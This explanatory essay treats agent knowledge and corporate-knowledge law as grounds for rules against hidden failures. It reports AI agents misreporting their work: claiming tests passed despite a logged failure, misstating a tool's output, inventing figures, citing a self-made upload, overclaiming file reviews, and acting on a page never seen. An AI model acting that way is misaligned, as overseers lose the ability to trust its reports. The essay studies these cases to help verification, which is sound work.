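Feng and colleagues examined the 722 cases in which an agent with Mem0 recalled a preference but failed to act on it. They repeated each task with the original conversation in the prompt, and then with a plain statement of the preference.

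| What happened when they repeated the task | Their diagnosis | All cases | Preference originally stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation was enough | Retrieval | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| Only the plain statement was enough | Comprehension | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Neither was enough | Application | 16.2% | 16.5% |

The retrieval figures may be somewhat high. Placing a conversation directly in the prompt makes it more prominent, which could also help a model that had received the memory the first time but overlooked it. All the memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and newer models may understand indirect remarks better.

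Other tests found a different mix of errors. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), agents had to use stored facts to fill in the details of tool calls. Missed retrievals were the largest category of error even for strong memory systems, but as the systems improved, a growing share of errors came from memories that agents retrieved and didn't use.

In all 722 of the Mem0 cases, the agent answered correctly when asked about the preference. One likely reason is that a direct question is a better search query. "Do I have any allergies?" resembles a note about an allergy, while "Order me a Thai dinner" does not. If a checker asks Maya's agent after the meal whether it knew about her allergy, the question may retrieve a note that was not retrieved before the order. In that case, the agent has algorithmic knowledge of the allergy if its procedure starts from the checker's question, but not if it starts from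 the request for dinner. The checker needs a log of what the search returned at the time to establish what the agent had in its context when it ordered.

### Whether the agent can tell that something is missing

After compaction, an agent may have no sign that it has forgotten anything. Waites tested this by compacting an agent's context after a single message and asking whether it had experienced compaction. It said no, although it could accurately describe the summary in its context. When he asked where the summary came from, it gave a confident but wrong explanation. Once he added a count of compactions to the prompt, it answered correctly. He demonstrated this with only one agent, and an agent can learn from a count only that something may be missing.

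Agents may also misdescribe memories they do have. One developer reported on a forum that an agent denied remembering earlier conversations even though its prompt contained a sentence retrieved from one of them. A search of 88 logged calls with retrieved memories found one such denial. This is an anecdote, and the developer could not determine the cause.

In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) argue that models lack basic information about the state of their own context. Their system, VISTA, divides the context into blocks and adds a dashboard that shows how large and how recent each block is, and whether the agent has archived it. Archiving moves a block's exact text to a file and leaves a short summary and the file's location in the context. They tested VISTA with Gemini 3 Flash on 75 long tasks and compared it with ReAct, a standard agent loop that has no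 tools for managing its context.

| Version | Tasks solved | Times agents archived text | Times agents recovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 22.7% | None | None |
| VISTA without the dashboard | 37.3% | 255 | 57 |
| VISTA without recovery | 45.3% | Not reported | None |
| Full VISTA | 50.7% | 69 | 105 |

Without the dashboard, agents archived text almost four times as often, recovered it about half as often, and solved fewer tasks. If the archive is inside the agent's boundary, they still knew everything they had put there. The full system scored 58.0% on a second benchmark, compared with 50.0% without the dashboard and 43.3% without recovery.

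The evidence that models are unaware of their own context is narrow. Xu and colleagues directly tested only whether models could judge the size of text, not whether they could tell what they had archived. Without the dashboard, four models' estimates of total context length had median errors of 43–84%.

An agent that saw a short entry such as "archived: Maya's email, with dietary details" would know there was something to check before ordering, though it would not know about the peanuts. A developer could add a rule requiring the agent to check.

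### Whether a larger store can make a fact harder to find

Most searches return a fixed number of notes, so adding notes can push a useful one out of the results. Suppose the search scores each note by its similarity to Maya's request for a Thai dinner and returns the two highest-scoring notes. The scores here are invented.

| Note | Score | Returned before the last note is added | Returned afterwards |
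|---|---|---|---|
| Maya likes Thai food | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |
| Maya is allergic to peanuts | 0.62 | Yes | No |
| Maya asked about pad thai on Monday | 0.83 | Not in the store | Yes |

This doesn't contradict the result that a wider boundary never takes away knowledge of a fact like this one. That result holds only for a fixed set of runs, and adding a note changes the runs. Let M be the original store, M′ the larger store, and T(M) the notes that a search returns from M. Then

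M ⊆ M′ does not imply T(M) ⊆ T(M′).

If the local state includes the store, the agent knows about the allergy both before and after the extra note is added, because the allergy note is still in the store. If the local state is the context, the agent has that fact when it orders before the extra note is added, but not when it orders afterwards.

Khan and Lipizzi's experiment shows the effect on a very small scale. Across 20 runs, the stores kept all 244 of the agents' notes, but each search returned at most eight. Every run with ten or fewer notes recalled all five facts. All 18 missed facts came from runs with 11 to 17 notes, although three of the runs with more than ten notes recalled everything. In every run, the agent's reply contained exactly the facts that the search had returned.

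The store's size alone probably didn't cause the misses, since blocking duplicate notes removed most of them. Extra notes can also help retrieval. For example, a search about Thai food would be more likely to find an added note saying "Maya can't eat satay" than the general note about peanuts.

This evidence doesn't show how quickly retrieval gets worse in a store with thousands of notes. Feng and colleagues expect the gap between recalling a preference and acting on it to be wider in real use, because each preference in their test came from a single passage with few competitors, but they did not vary the size of the store to test this.

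A developer could have the search return more notes, but more of the notes would then compete with each other in the context. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that models retrieve an item from their own context less accurately when many similar items compete with it. Perrier and Bennett also prove that adding retrieval can make an agent less likely to have all the items it needs at the same step. In their example, an agent starts with a short block of text that contains every item, and long retrieved passages then push part of that block out of the context. If the agent had kept Maya's allergy in such a block, a search that returned several long restaurant reviews could push the allergy out just before the order.

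## A company, or a team of agents, whose members each hold part of a fact

Sometimes each member of a group holds part of a fact and nobody holds all of it. Companies had this problem long before there were teams of language-model agents. American courts have disagreed about whether a company can know something that none of its employees knows.

### Adding together what bank employees knew

In 1983 and 1984, James McDonough made 31 cash withdrawals from one branch of the Bank of New England. Each time, he handed a single teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received one sum of more than $10,000. Banks had to report cash transactions above that amount within 15 days, and wilfully failing to do so was a crime. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until 1985, after a grand jury demanded its records. A jury convicted it on 31 counts.

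The trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew whatever any one employee had learned in the course of the job. She added that the jury could combine what different employees knew, so that if one knew part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank appealed, arguing that this allowed a jury to convict it merely for poor internal communication.

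Bownes (1987), writing for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, rejected that argument. He reasoned that companies divide knowledge into compartments, and that a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had all the pieces. He called the instruction "not only proper but necessary".

The crime required wilfulness as well as knowledge, so the jury could not convict the bank on combined knowledge alone. Wilfulness required the jury to find either that a particular employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations.

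The jury may not have needed to combine different employees' knowledge. The two head tellers knew how McDonough made his withdrawals and knew about the duty to report. A former teller testified that one of them had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". But the jury acquitted both head tellers of helping the bank to break the law, so it may have relied on what the bank knew as an institution. The court approved of combining employees' knowledge, but it isn't clear that the verdict depended on it.

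### A court that refused to pool knowledge

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the recycling of radioactive materials. Its contracts required it to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose, but it also worked for companies involved in that recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. A jury found that SAIC had knowingly submitted 60 false claims, and the trial court ordered it to pay about $6.5 million.

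The trial judge told the jury to treat the employees' knowledge as "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, the jury could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation*, Tatel (2010) held that this instruction conflicted with the Act, and his court ordered a new trial on the false claims. He pointed out that the instruction allowed the jury to find SAIC liable even if no employee knew about both the Commission's contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts.

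The Act defines "knowingly" to cover actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Tatel argued that this definition already deals with the compartments that worried Bownes. If a company's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, the government could try to prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness. If the government could prove neither, the company had made an honest or merely negligent mistake, which the Act does not punish.

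Tatel didn't say that Bownes was wrong, but he distinguished the bank's case because the two courts were interpreting different statutes and because proof of the bank's intent had depended on the intent of specific employees. He thought the evidence against SAIC would have allowed a jury to find that individual employees knew enough, but he couldn't be confident that this jury had reached its verdict that way.

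### Distributed knowledge

The collective pool has a close counterpart in the formal theory of knowledge. Let G be a group of agents, each with its own local state. Then:

The group has distributed knowledge of φ at (r, t), written D_G φ, if and only if φ holds at every (r′, t′) in R where every member of G has the same local state as at (r, t).

This is the definition of K φ with the boundary drawn around the whole group. If the group has only one member, D_G φ and K φ are the same.

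Suppose a company uses a team of three agents to pay its suppliers. A registry agent looks up who owns each account, a screening agent reads the sanctions list, and a payment agent makes the payments. Account 4471 belongs to either Harlow Shipping or Mercer Foods. Harlow may or may not be on the list, but Mercer is not on it in any run. Let φ be "the owner of account 4471 is on the sanctions list".

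| Run | Registry agent's context | Screening agent's context | Payment agent's context | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harlow owns 4471 | Harlow is on the list | "Pay 4471" | True |
| 2 | Harlow owns 4471 | Harlow is not on the list | "Pay 4471" | False |
| 3 | Mercer owns 4471 | Harlow is on the list | "Pay 4471" | False |
| 4 | Mercer owns 4471 | Harlow is not on the list | "Pay 4471" | False |

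Suppose run 1 is the actual run. The registry agent can't rule out run 2, the screening agent can't rule out run 3, and the payment agent can't rule out any of the runs. No agent knows φ. But run 1 is the only run in which all three have these local states, so the team has distributed knowledge of φ.

The payment agent can't act on this knowledge, because its context is the same in all four runs. If it always pays, it pays a company on the sanctions list in run 1, and if it always refuses, it turns away a legitimate supplier in the other three. A more capable model would face the same choice. D_G φ describes what someone could work out from all three contexts, but no agent in this team has all three.

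### The message that would stop the payment

If the registry agent told the screening agent that Harlow owns account 4471, the screening agent could rule out run 3 and would know φ. Its instruction to stop would still have to reach the payment agent before the payment went out. Sending only "I have found the owner" would not help, because the registry agent could send that message in every run.

Neither agent has a particular reason to start this exchange, because the registry agent doesn't know that Harlow is on the list and the screening agent doesn't know that Harlow owns the account. The developer has to make the exchange routine, for example by having the registry agent send every owner's name to the screening agent before each payment. This is easy when the developer knows in advance which two facts matter together, but much harder when agents read thousands of documents and any pair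 of facts might matter. The sub-calls of a recursive language model can fail in the same way if each returns a short answer that leaves out a detail another one needs.

Even if every agent received all the facts, one of them would still have to put them together. Distributed knowledge (D_G φ), like K φ, doesn't depend on whether any agent can do this, so it is broader than the pool in the SAIC case, which had to give a "reasonably complete picture". Tatel's objection that pooling can turn a communication failure into knowledge applies even more strongly to distributed knowledge.

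Suppose the team has a rule not to pay an account if it knows that the owner is on the sanctions list. A checker that pools the agents' information would conclude that the team broke the rule in run 1, while one that follows Tatel's approach would conclude that the team did not, unless someone deliberately or recklessly kept the agents from sharing their information.

Like any wider boundary, pooling has the opposite effect on a rule that allows a payment only if the team knows that the owner is not on the list. In run 2, the team has this distributed knowledge, but the payment agent pays without consulting the other two. With pooling, this counts as compliance, even though the agent would have made the same payment in run 1. If a rule requires a check, the developer should name the agent that must have the result before it acts.

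### Scoring a company's best search

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a measure that would count a fact as known only if the company could establish it quickly and reliably. He starts from the extended mind thesis and treats a company's databases, search tools and language models as parts of its mind. Each procedure for establishing a fact may retrieve documents, generate an answer and verify it, and each of these steps has an error rate. The score of a procedure is:

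speed factor = 1 ÷ (1 + expected time ÷ reference time)

total error = 1 − (1 − retrieval error) × (1 − generation error) × (1 − verification error)

score = speed factor × (1 − total error)

The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available procedure. The company knows the fact if this score reaches a threshold, which depends on the stakes or the legal standard.

Suppose the payment company has a procedure that finds an account's owner and checks the name against the sanctions list. It takes 2 seconds on average, and the reference time is 10 seconds. The errors are 0.05 for retrieval, 0.03 for generation and 0.02 for verification.

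speed factor = 1 ÷ (1 + 2 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.833

1 − total error = 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.903

score ≈ 0.833 × 0.903 ≈ 0.75

The company therefore knows whatever this procedure establishes if the threshold is 0.7, but not if it is 0.8.

The formula for total error assumes that the three steps fail independently. Perrier says to measure their joint error if they don't. This seems likely to matter when the same language model writes an answer and then checks it.

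He also wants companies to use cautious estimates of their error rates. One standard formula adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n) to the error measured on n test cases, which gives an upper limit with confidence 1 − δ. With 1,000 cases for each step and 95% confidence in each limit, the margin is about 0.039. Adding it to all three errors lowers the score to about 0.67, so the company no longer knows the fact even at a threshold of 0.7. It could come to know the fact again by running more tests, without changing the procedure or learning anything new about the account.

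Perrier has tried this proposal only in what he calls toy simulations. It has some appeal for a checker because a company can measure time and error rates, and a court could examine the logs of its searches as evidence. The measure also resembles algorithmic knowledge with a limit on resources.

### Searches that nobody ran, and searches that were slow

Like algorithmic knowledge, the basic measure counts a fact as known even if nobody has looked for it. In run 1, the payment company would count as knowing that the owner of account 4471 is on the sanctions list as soon as the two-second procedure was available.

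A related problem is that the score depends on time and error rates, not on what the search finds. A procedure that settles whether the owner is on the list would seem to have the same score for "the owner is on the list" and "the owner is not on the list", so the company would apparently know both before anyone runs the procedure. The score is better understood as a measure of how well the company could find out whether a claim is true.

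Perrier deals with part of this when he applies the measure to law. He says a company has actual knowledge only if it has run a procedure with a high enough score. An available procedure that nobody ran can support only constructive knowledge, meaning what the company ought to have known. But he stretches "available" to include a procedure the company could build but hasn't. In one example, a bank uses an old system to detect money laundering while its competitors use a better one. The bank has the data and staff to build the better system, so Perrier suggests a regulator could still argue that it had constructive knowledge of the laundering.

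His treatment of speed is harder to defend, because he applies it even to actual knowledge. In his main simulation, an imaginary company called LegacyCorp searched 62 documents by keyword, while ModernCorp used semantic search and a language model. In the task meant to illustrate actual knowledge, both companies found the answer without error.

| Company | Time | Total error | Score | Known at a threshold of 0.7 |
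|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegacyCorp | 5.90 seconds | 0 | 0.63 | No |
| ModernCorp | 2.06 seconds | 0 | 0.83 | Yes |

LegacyCorp's search found the right documents, but by this measure the company still didn't know the fact, because the search took nearly six seconds. With a reference time of a minute, it would have scored about 0.91 and counted as knowing it. A rule against knowingly paying sanctioned companies should not excuse a company just because its accurate search was slow.

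Speed is more relevant to what a company ought to have known than to what it knew. Perrier reasonably argues that a board has a weaker excuse for ignorance if it could have found a fact in milliseconds than if the search would have taken a team of archivists months, but this doesn't show that the board knew the fact.

### Actual knowledge and what someone ought to have known

A court finds actual knowledge when a person or company knew the fact. It may infer this from the circumstances, including what a reasonable person would have noticed. It finds constructive knowledge when a reasonable person in the same position would have known the fact, even if the person or company did not.

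Wilful blindness lies between the two. Perrier reports that the US Supreme Court requires that a fact was highly probable and that the defendant took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. In one of his examples, a regulator warns a financial firm that certain transactions may be attempts to evade sanctions. A query would find them in a few seconds, but a manager tells staff not to run new checks until the next audit.

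The table applies these standards to the company that pays account 4471. In every row, the company's agents hold both halves of the fact between them.

| What happened before the payment | What the company knew |
|---|---|
| An employee read a report that named Harlow as the owner and showed it on the list | Actual knowledge |
| A manager strongly suspected a match and told staff not to check | Wilful blindness |
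| Nobody suspected a match, but a reasonable company would have checked | Constructive knowledge |
| The company made reasonable checks, which missed the match | None of these |

Distributed knowledge is the same in all four rows, so it can't distinguish a company that avoided the truth from one that looked carefully and missed it. A high score on Perrier's measure may show that a check was reliable and took few resources, but establishing wilful blindness also requires showing that the company suspected the fact and chose not to check. Perrier suggests that a regulator could treat reliance on a poor keyword search as a deliberate choice to avoid knowledge, but a company might use a poor search only because its software is old.

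### The programmer's knowledge in a cryptocurrency trade

In the first row of the table, a human employee read the report. If the screening agent had read it instead, someone would have to decide whether the agent's information counted as the company's knowledge. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar question about trading software in a case between Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, a company that traded on it.

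B2C2's software set its prices from other orders on the exchange. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of another currency, Ethereum, in case there were too few orders. In April 2017, Quoine, which ran the exchange, changed some passwords but failed to update one of its own programs, which stopped placing orders properly. Few orders were left, and the exchange automatically placed buy orders for two customers who had borrowed to trade. B2C2's software sold them Ethereum for about 10 bitcoin a unit, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine discovered this the next day and cancelled the 13 trades.

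When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the trades were void or could be undone because B2C2 had known, or ought to have known, that the buyers were making a mistake. But no person at B2C2 was aware of the trades when the software made them. If the court had looked only for human knowledge at that moment, it could not have found that any company trading by software knew of a mistake.

Menon (2020), giving the majority judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, held that the court should examine what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's software was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so the court could work backwards from an output to the programmer's reasons for it. It asked whether Boonen had actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

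Critics had objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that has yet to happen. Menon replied that it is enough for the programmer to foresee that kind of mistake, without its details, and design the software to exploit it. The majority found that Boonen had not done so. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm" of events to know of the buyers' mistake. The cancellation was therefore a breach of contract.

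The courts also had to decide when the programmer's knowledge mattered. SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* quotes the trial judge, who referred to the programmer's state of mind when the relevant part of the program was written. Menon extended the period to when the contract was made and included the knowledge of whoever was running the software. Otherwise, someone could discover a mistake after writing the program, leave it running to profit from the mistake, and still claim not to have known.

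This approach would suit the payment team if ordinary code decided when to pay. Suppose a developer wrote code that pays without waiting for the screening agent. A court could ask what the developer knew about the risk when writing it, and whether anyone later saw in the logs that payments were going out before the checks finished. The knower would then be a person outside the software.

It is less suited to decisions that a language model makes. Menon's reasoning relied on software that could do only what its programmer had told it. Even if a developer fixes a language model's settings so that the same text always produces the same reply, the developer did not choose that reply and often can't say why the model gave it. The extended period is easier to apply to language models, because a company that knows its agents are making a certain kind of mistake and leaves them running has knowledge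 of its own.

### Responsibility for what an agent does

Another approach is to treat the software like an employee. The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White argued in 2011 that the law could regard an artificial agent as the legal agent of whoever uses it, and attribute what it knows to that person or company. On this view, the company could know what the screening agent had read even if no employee had read it. A court would still have to decide whether to combine that knowledge with what the registry agent had read.

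In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a similar argument about responsibility. They argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of the people or organisations that deploy them. Discussing a German ruling that made Google liable for errors in its AI-generated search summaries, they say a company would be liable for false statements in summaries by human writers and should not escape liability by using software instead. This approach can establish who is liable for an error but not what anyone knew, so it doesn't help much with a rule that applies only to knowing violations.

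Amazon is in a legal dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agents logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request. The payments news site PYMNTS reports that in March 2026 a US federal court temporarily blocked the agents because Amazon had not authorised their access, even though the users had. On 5 August, an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers. Goryachev, writing on a personal blog, interprets the appeal ruling as placing responsibility on the person who directs the agent.

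That reading would not cover an agent that breaks into a system without anyone directing it to. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) notes that Perplexity's agents were acting for human users. It also reports law firms' view that no court has yet considered how to determine intent when an AI program rather than a human causes an intrusion. If a team of agents caused an intrusion, a court might find that one agent had read that access was forbidden, but that the intrusion was carried out by another agent that had not read this.

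## An agent that must not hide a failed test: one rule checked at each boundary

With a single agent there is no need to decide whose knowledge to combine, but the choice of boundary can still reverse a verdict. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent not to report success if it knows that a test failed. The agent changes some billing code, and then:

1. The agent runs a script that tests five packages in turn.
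2. A refund test in the third package fails, and line 2,310 of the output records the failure. The script carries on, and the output ends with the last package's result, "240 passed".
3. The scaffold saves all 4,000 lines to a log on disk. It puts the first 100 and last 100 lines in the context, with the note "3,800 lines omitted" between them.
4. The agent tells the developer that all tests passed.

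The agent has a tool for opening files but never opens the log. The script's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure, comes from the last package, so it also indicates success.

### The rule as a duty and as a permission

Temporal-epistemic logic combines K with operators for time. G p means that p holds at every moment of a run. p S q, read "p since q", means that q held at some moment, now or earlier, and that p has held at every moment after it. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", we can define:

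failed = (¬start) S fail

passed = ((¬start) S finish) ∧ ¬failed

Here "start" is true when a test run begins, "fail" when a test fails, and "finish" when a run ends with every test completed. So "failed" means a test has failed since the latest run began, and "passed" means the latest run finished without a failure. A simpler formula that checked for any past failure would stop the agent from reporting success even after it had fixed the bug and rerun the tests.

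The developer's rule is a duty not to report success in certain circumstances:

G (K failed → ¬report)

The developer could instead have written a permission, "report success only if you know that all tests passed":

G (report → K passed)

The permission is stricter than the duty. If K passed is true, the tests passed, because an agent can know only what is true. That means no test failed, so K failed is false. An agent that follows the permission therefore also follows the duty, even if a checker uses a different boundary for each.

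The reverse doesn't hold. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark of how agents report failed tool calls, gives the example of an agent that claims the tests pass after the test runner has crashed. If no test had failed before the crash, the agent has followed the duty but broken the permission, because the run never finished.

### Verdicts on the duty

We can work out what the agent knew by comparing the actual run with a clean run, in which the refund test passes but the first and last 100 lines are the same as in the actual run.

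| What counts as the local state | Same in the clean run? | K failed | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | False | Followed |
| Context | Yes | False | Followed |
| Context and log | No | True | Broken |
| Whole scaffold | No | True | Broken |

Training ended before the tests ran, so the weights provide only invariant knowledge. The verdict for the context uses state knowledge. Perfect recall would give the same verdict here, because the scaffold has removed nothing from the context since the task began.

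The verdict for the context and log uses implicit knowledge, because the log determines whether a test failed. With algorithmic knowledge, the verdict depends on whether the agent's procedure may search the log. If it may, one command would find the failure, so the agent has broken the duty. If the agent may answer only from its context, it can't establish that a test failed, so it has followed the duty.

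The verdict for the whole scaffold is based on the combined information of the model and the test runner, like distributed knowledge in a team. It differs from the verdict for the context and stored files only if the log disappears. Suppose the scaffold had deleted the log before the agent reported, but the test runner still had a count of failures in memory. The agent would then have followed the duty if the boundary contained only the context and stored files, but not if it contained the whole scaffold.

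Research on concurrent programs offers a reason to prefer the context as the agent's boundary. In *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic*, Nemati and Dam (2025) study threads, parts of a program that run at the same time and share memory. In their logic, a thread observes its own local state, and a value in shared memory becomes part of that state only when the thread reads it. If the log is like shared memory, the agent doesn't know about the failure until it reads the log.

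This suits a rule against hiding failures, since an agent can hardly hide a failure it has never come across. But the agent had a note in its context that 3,800 lines were missing, and it reported on them anyway. The rule doesn't cover this carelessness unless the boundary includes the log.

### Verdicts on the permission

The permission does cover it. An agent can't know something false, so when a test has failed, K passed is false at every boundary, and the agent has broken the permission at each one. The checker needs only the test result to establish this.

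The boundary matters only if the tests did pass. In the clean run, the agent receives the same 200 lines and again reports that all tests passed.

| What counts as the local state | Permission when a test failed | Permission when all tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Broken | Broken |
| Context | Broken | Broken |
| Context and log | Broken | Followed |
| Whole scaffold | Broken | Followed |

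If the boundary is the context, the agent's report in the clean run was true only by luck, because the context would have been the same if the missing lines had contained a failure. If the boundary includes a complete and reliable log, K passed is true whenever the tests passed. The permission then means the same as "report success only if all tests passed", so the word "know" is redundant.

A developer who chooses the wide boundary still can't ignore the context. Suppose an agent decides what to report from its context alone. By Moses's theorem about necessary conditions, it can follow even this simpler rule in every run only if its context shows when the tests have passed. If it sometimes reports success without this information, it will comply in runs where the tests pass and break the rule in others.

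However, an agent can break the permission through an honest mistake. Suppose a faulty test runner prints "passed" for a test that failed, and the agent reads all 4,000 lines before reporting success. The agent has broken the permission at every boundary, although it did everything the developer could reasonably ask. A developer who wants to judge the agent's conduct could instead require it to have received a complete report of passing tests, whether or not the report was accurate.

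The permission also covers only the latest run. If a colleague edits the billing code after a clean run, an agent that has read the whole log still knows that the run passed, but not that the current code would pass. Nemati and Dam's logic deals with the same problem in threads. A thread can rely on a fact it established at its last step only if nothing the other threads may do could have made it false since.

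### When the failure is in the context but a probe misses it

Suppose the scaffold puts all 4,000 lines in the context. The agent still reports success, and a probe for test failures detects nothing just before the report. If a passing test never produces a line like line 2,310, then K failed is true for the context, so the agent has broken the duty at that boundary and at every wider one.

The probe matters only if the developer has defined knowledge as a representation that the model can use. Even then, a negative result is weak evidence that the model didn't know about the failed test when the context plainly states that it failed. Asking the model afterwards which tests failed doesn't establish what it knew when it wrote its report either, because the question may prompt it to look for a failure that had no influence on the report.

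A verifier should therefore record the separate findings as well as the verdict:

- the exact text of the context when the agent wrote its report, with the model's version and settings
- the complete log, the exit codes, and the scaffold's rule for cutting output
- the boundary and the alternative runs that the verifier considered
- the layer and token that the probe used, and its error rates on similar transcripts
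- the wording of any question put to the model afterwards, and all of its answers

Reporting that "the failure was in the context, and a probe that misses one such fact in ten did not find it" is more useful than reporting that "the agent did not know", because a reader who defines knowledge differently can still reach a verdict from the first.

### A misreported tool result traced inside the model

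Researchers have rarely traced a misreported tool result inside a model, but Anthropic gives one example in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document that describes its tests of the model. Anthropic found that the model sometimes misrepresented a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising. In one test, the correct answer to a maths problem was 491 and the tool returned 492, but the model claimed that the tool had returned 491.

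Anthropic traced which internal features had contributed to this answer. The model had computed 491 from the description of the program before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, its attention to the tool's result favoured a number ending in 92, but its attention to the earlier computation favoured one ending in 91 and had more influence. Anthropic concludes that this competition, not an intention to deceive, produced the false report.

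But after the model had written "491", features associated with deception and mistakes became active. Anthropic had also trained a version of the model to describe activations in words, and one description it gave was "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When Anthropic had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model recognised the discrepancy once it had made the false claim.

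The timing is important for a rule about knowledge. Before the model replied, the number 492 was in its context, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. By the context definition, the agent knew what the tool had returned, and there is good evidence that the model had represented it too. The evidence that the model recognised its own claim as false comes from later tokens. It would be more relevant to a duty to correct mistakes, such as

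G (K misreported → F correct),

where F means "now or at some later moment". This is a detailed account of one episode, and labels such as "deception" are researchers' interpretations of what a feature responds to. Anthropic says it has no evidence that the behaviour extends to other forms of deception.

### What studies of behaviour can establish

Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* summarises six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026. In one, a model could not find earnings figures for a California county, so it invented them and presented them as facts from a legitimate source. In another, an agent found the right names for a list of lakes but couldn't provide the browser citation that the task required, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited the upload. These accounts describe the models' behaviour but not their activations.

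Behaviour alone can establish some breaches. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines false success as a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. Every false success therefore breaks a permission of the form "report completion only if you know the task is complete", wherever the agent's boundary is drawn. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. This figure doesn't measure how often agents broke the corresponding duty to report a failure they knew about, because some of them may have had no evidence that they had failed.

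The evidence is sometimes in the agent's own context. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) required agents to review files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs were misleading. Some agents claimed a complete review although their own context contradicted it, and others did not mention the unread files.

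An agent that claims a complete review in this way differs from the one with the shortened test output because its context contains the tool calls that show which files it opened. So even if the boundary is the context, it breaks a duty not to call a review complete when it knows otherwise. An agent that only fails to mention the gap doesn't break that duty, so a developer who wants it to disclose the gap needs a rule that requires disclosure.

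An unsupported claim can also lead to further actions. In one run from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent said it could see a page of reservation details, but it had not taken the snapshot that would have shown it the page. It then created two real calendar events from the supposed reservation. The paper recommends judging a run by what the tools returned and what the agent produced, as well as by the agent's account. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, language models that judge transcripts can, like a trusting user, treat confident wording as evidence that the agent finished its task.

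### Whether the tool signals its failure

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied when agents misreport a failed tool call. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, they forced a model to call a tool that never returned a usable answer. The questions asked for values that only the tool could supply, such as the balance of an invented bank account. They counted a response as honest if it reported the failure, and as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or refused and blamed a made-up restriction. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to base its answer on the tool's result. Each row covers 86 questions.

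| What the tool returned | Status in the result | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0.0% |
| Time-out | Error | 0.0% |
| Result cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| Result without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
| Out-of-date or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Corrupted value | OK | 23.3% |
| Redacted value | OK | 45.3% |

The model was honest whenever the tool signalled an error. When the status was "OK", the model had to recognise the failure from the rest of the result, and it often didn't report the failure. These labels describe only the responses, so they can't show whether the model represented the failure but ignored it, or never recognised it.

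The low rate for results that were cut off is only mildly reassuring for the test example, because the missing value in Sethi and colleagues' questions left an obvious gap, whereas the shortened test output ends with "240 passed", which looks like an answer. A developer could remove much of the risk by making the script return an error if any package fails and having the scaffold always forward the total number of failures.

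Sethi and colleagues also reduced dishonest responses by adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" as a retrieval status before it answered. Across the 688 questions in their main analysis, the rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. By their measure, the status was accurate in at least 99.7% of cases. For the coding agent, a developer could require "passed", "failed" or "incomplete", and simple software could then compare the agent's choice with the log. Most of this evidence comes from a 2025 model, although three other models showed the same problem.

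### When a fact was true and when the system recorded it

A complete log doesn't establish what an agent knew unless it shows when each entry arrived. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) applies the bi-temporal record, an idea from database research, to agents' memories. Such a record gives both when a fact was true and when the system recorded it. Banu's design only adds records, so a later correction leaves the earlier record in place.

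Suppose the refund test fails at 14:02 and the agent reports success at 14:05. To apply a rule about what the agent knew, a checker also needs to know when the failure entered the agent's context.

| Log records the failure | Failure enters the context | Known from the context at 14:05 | Known from the context and log at 14:05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03 | 14:04 | Yes | Yes |
| 14:03 | 14:07 | No | Yes |
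| 14:03 | Never | No | Yes |
| 14:06 | Never | No | No |

Someone who reads the log the next day will find the same failure, timed at 14:02, in every row. Without the other two times, a checker might blame an agent for ignoring a record that did not yet exist.

Provenance records, which show where a fact came from, are useful for similar reasons. In OpenAI's example, a record of who uploaded the page and when would reveal that the agent had created its own source, which a citation normally would not.

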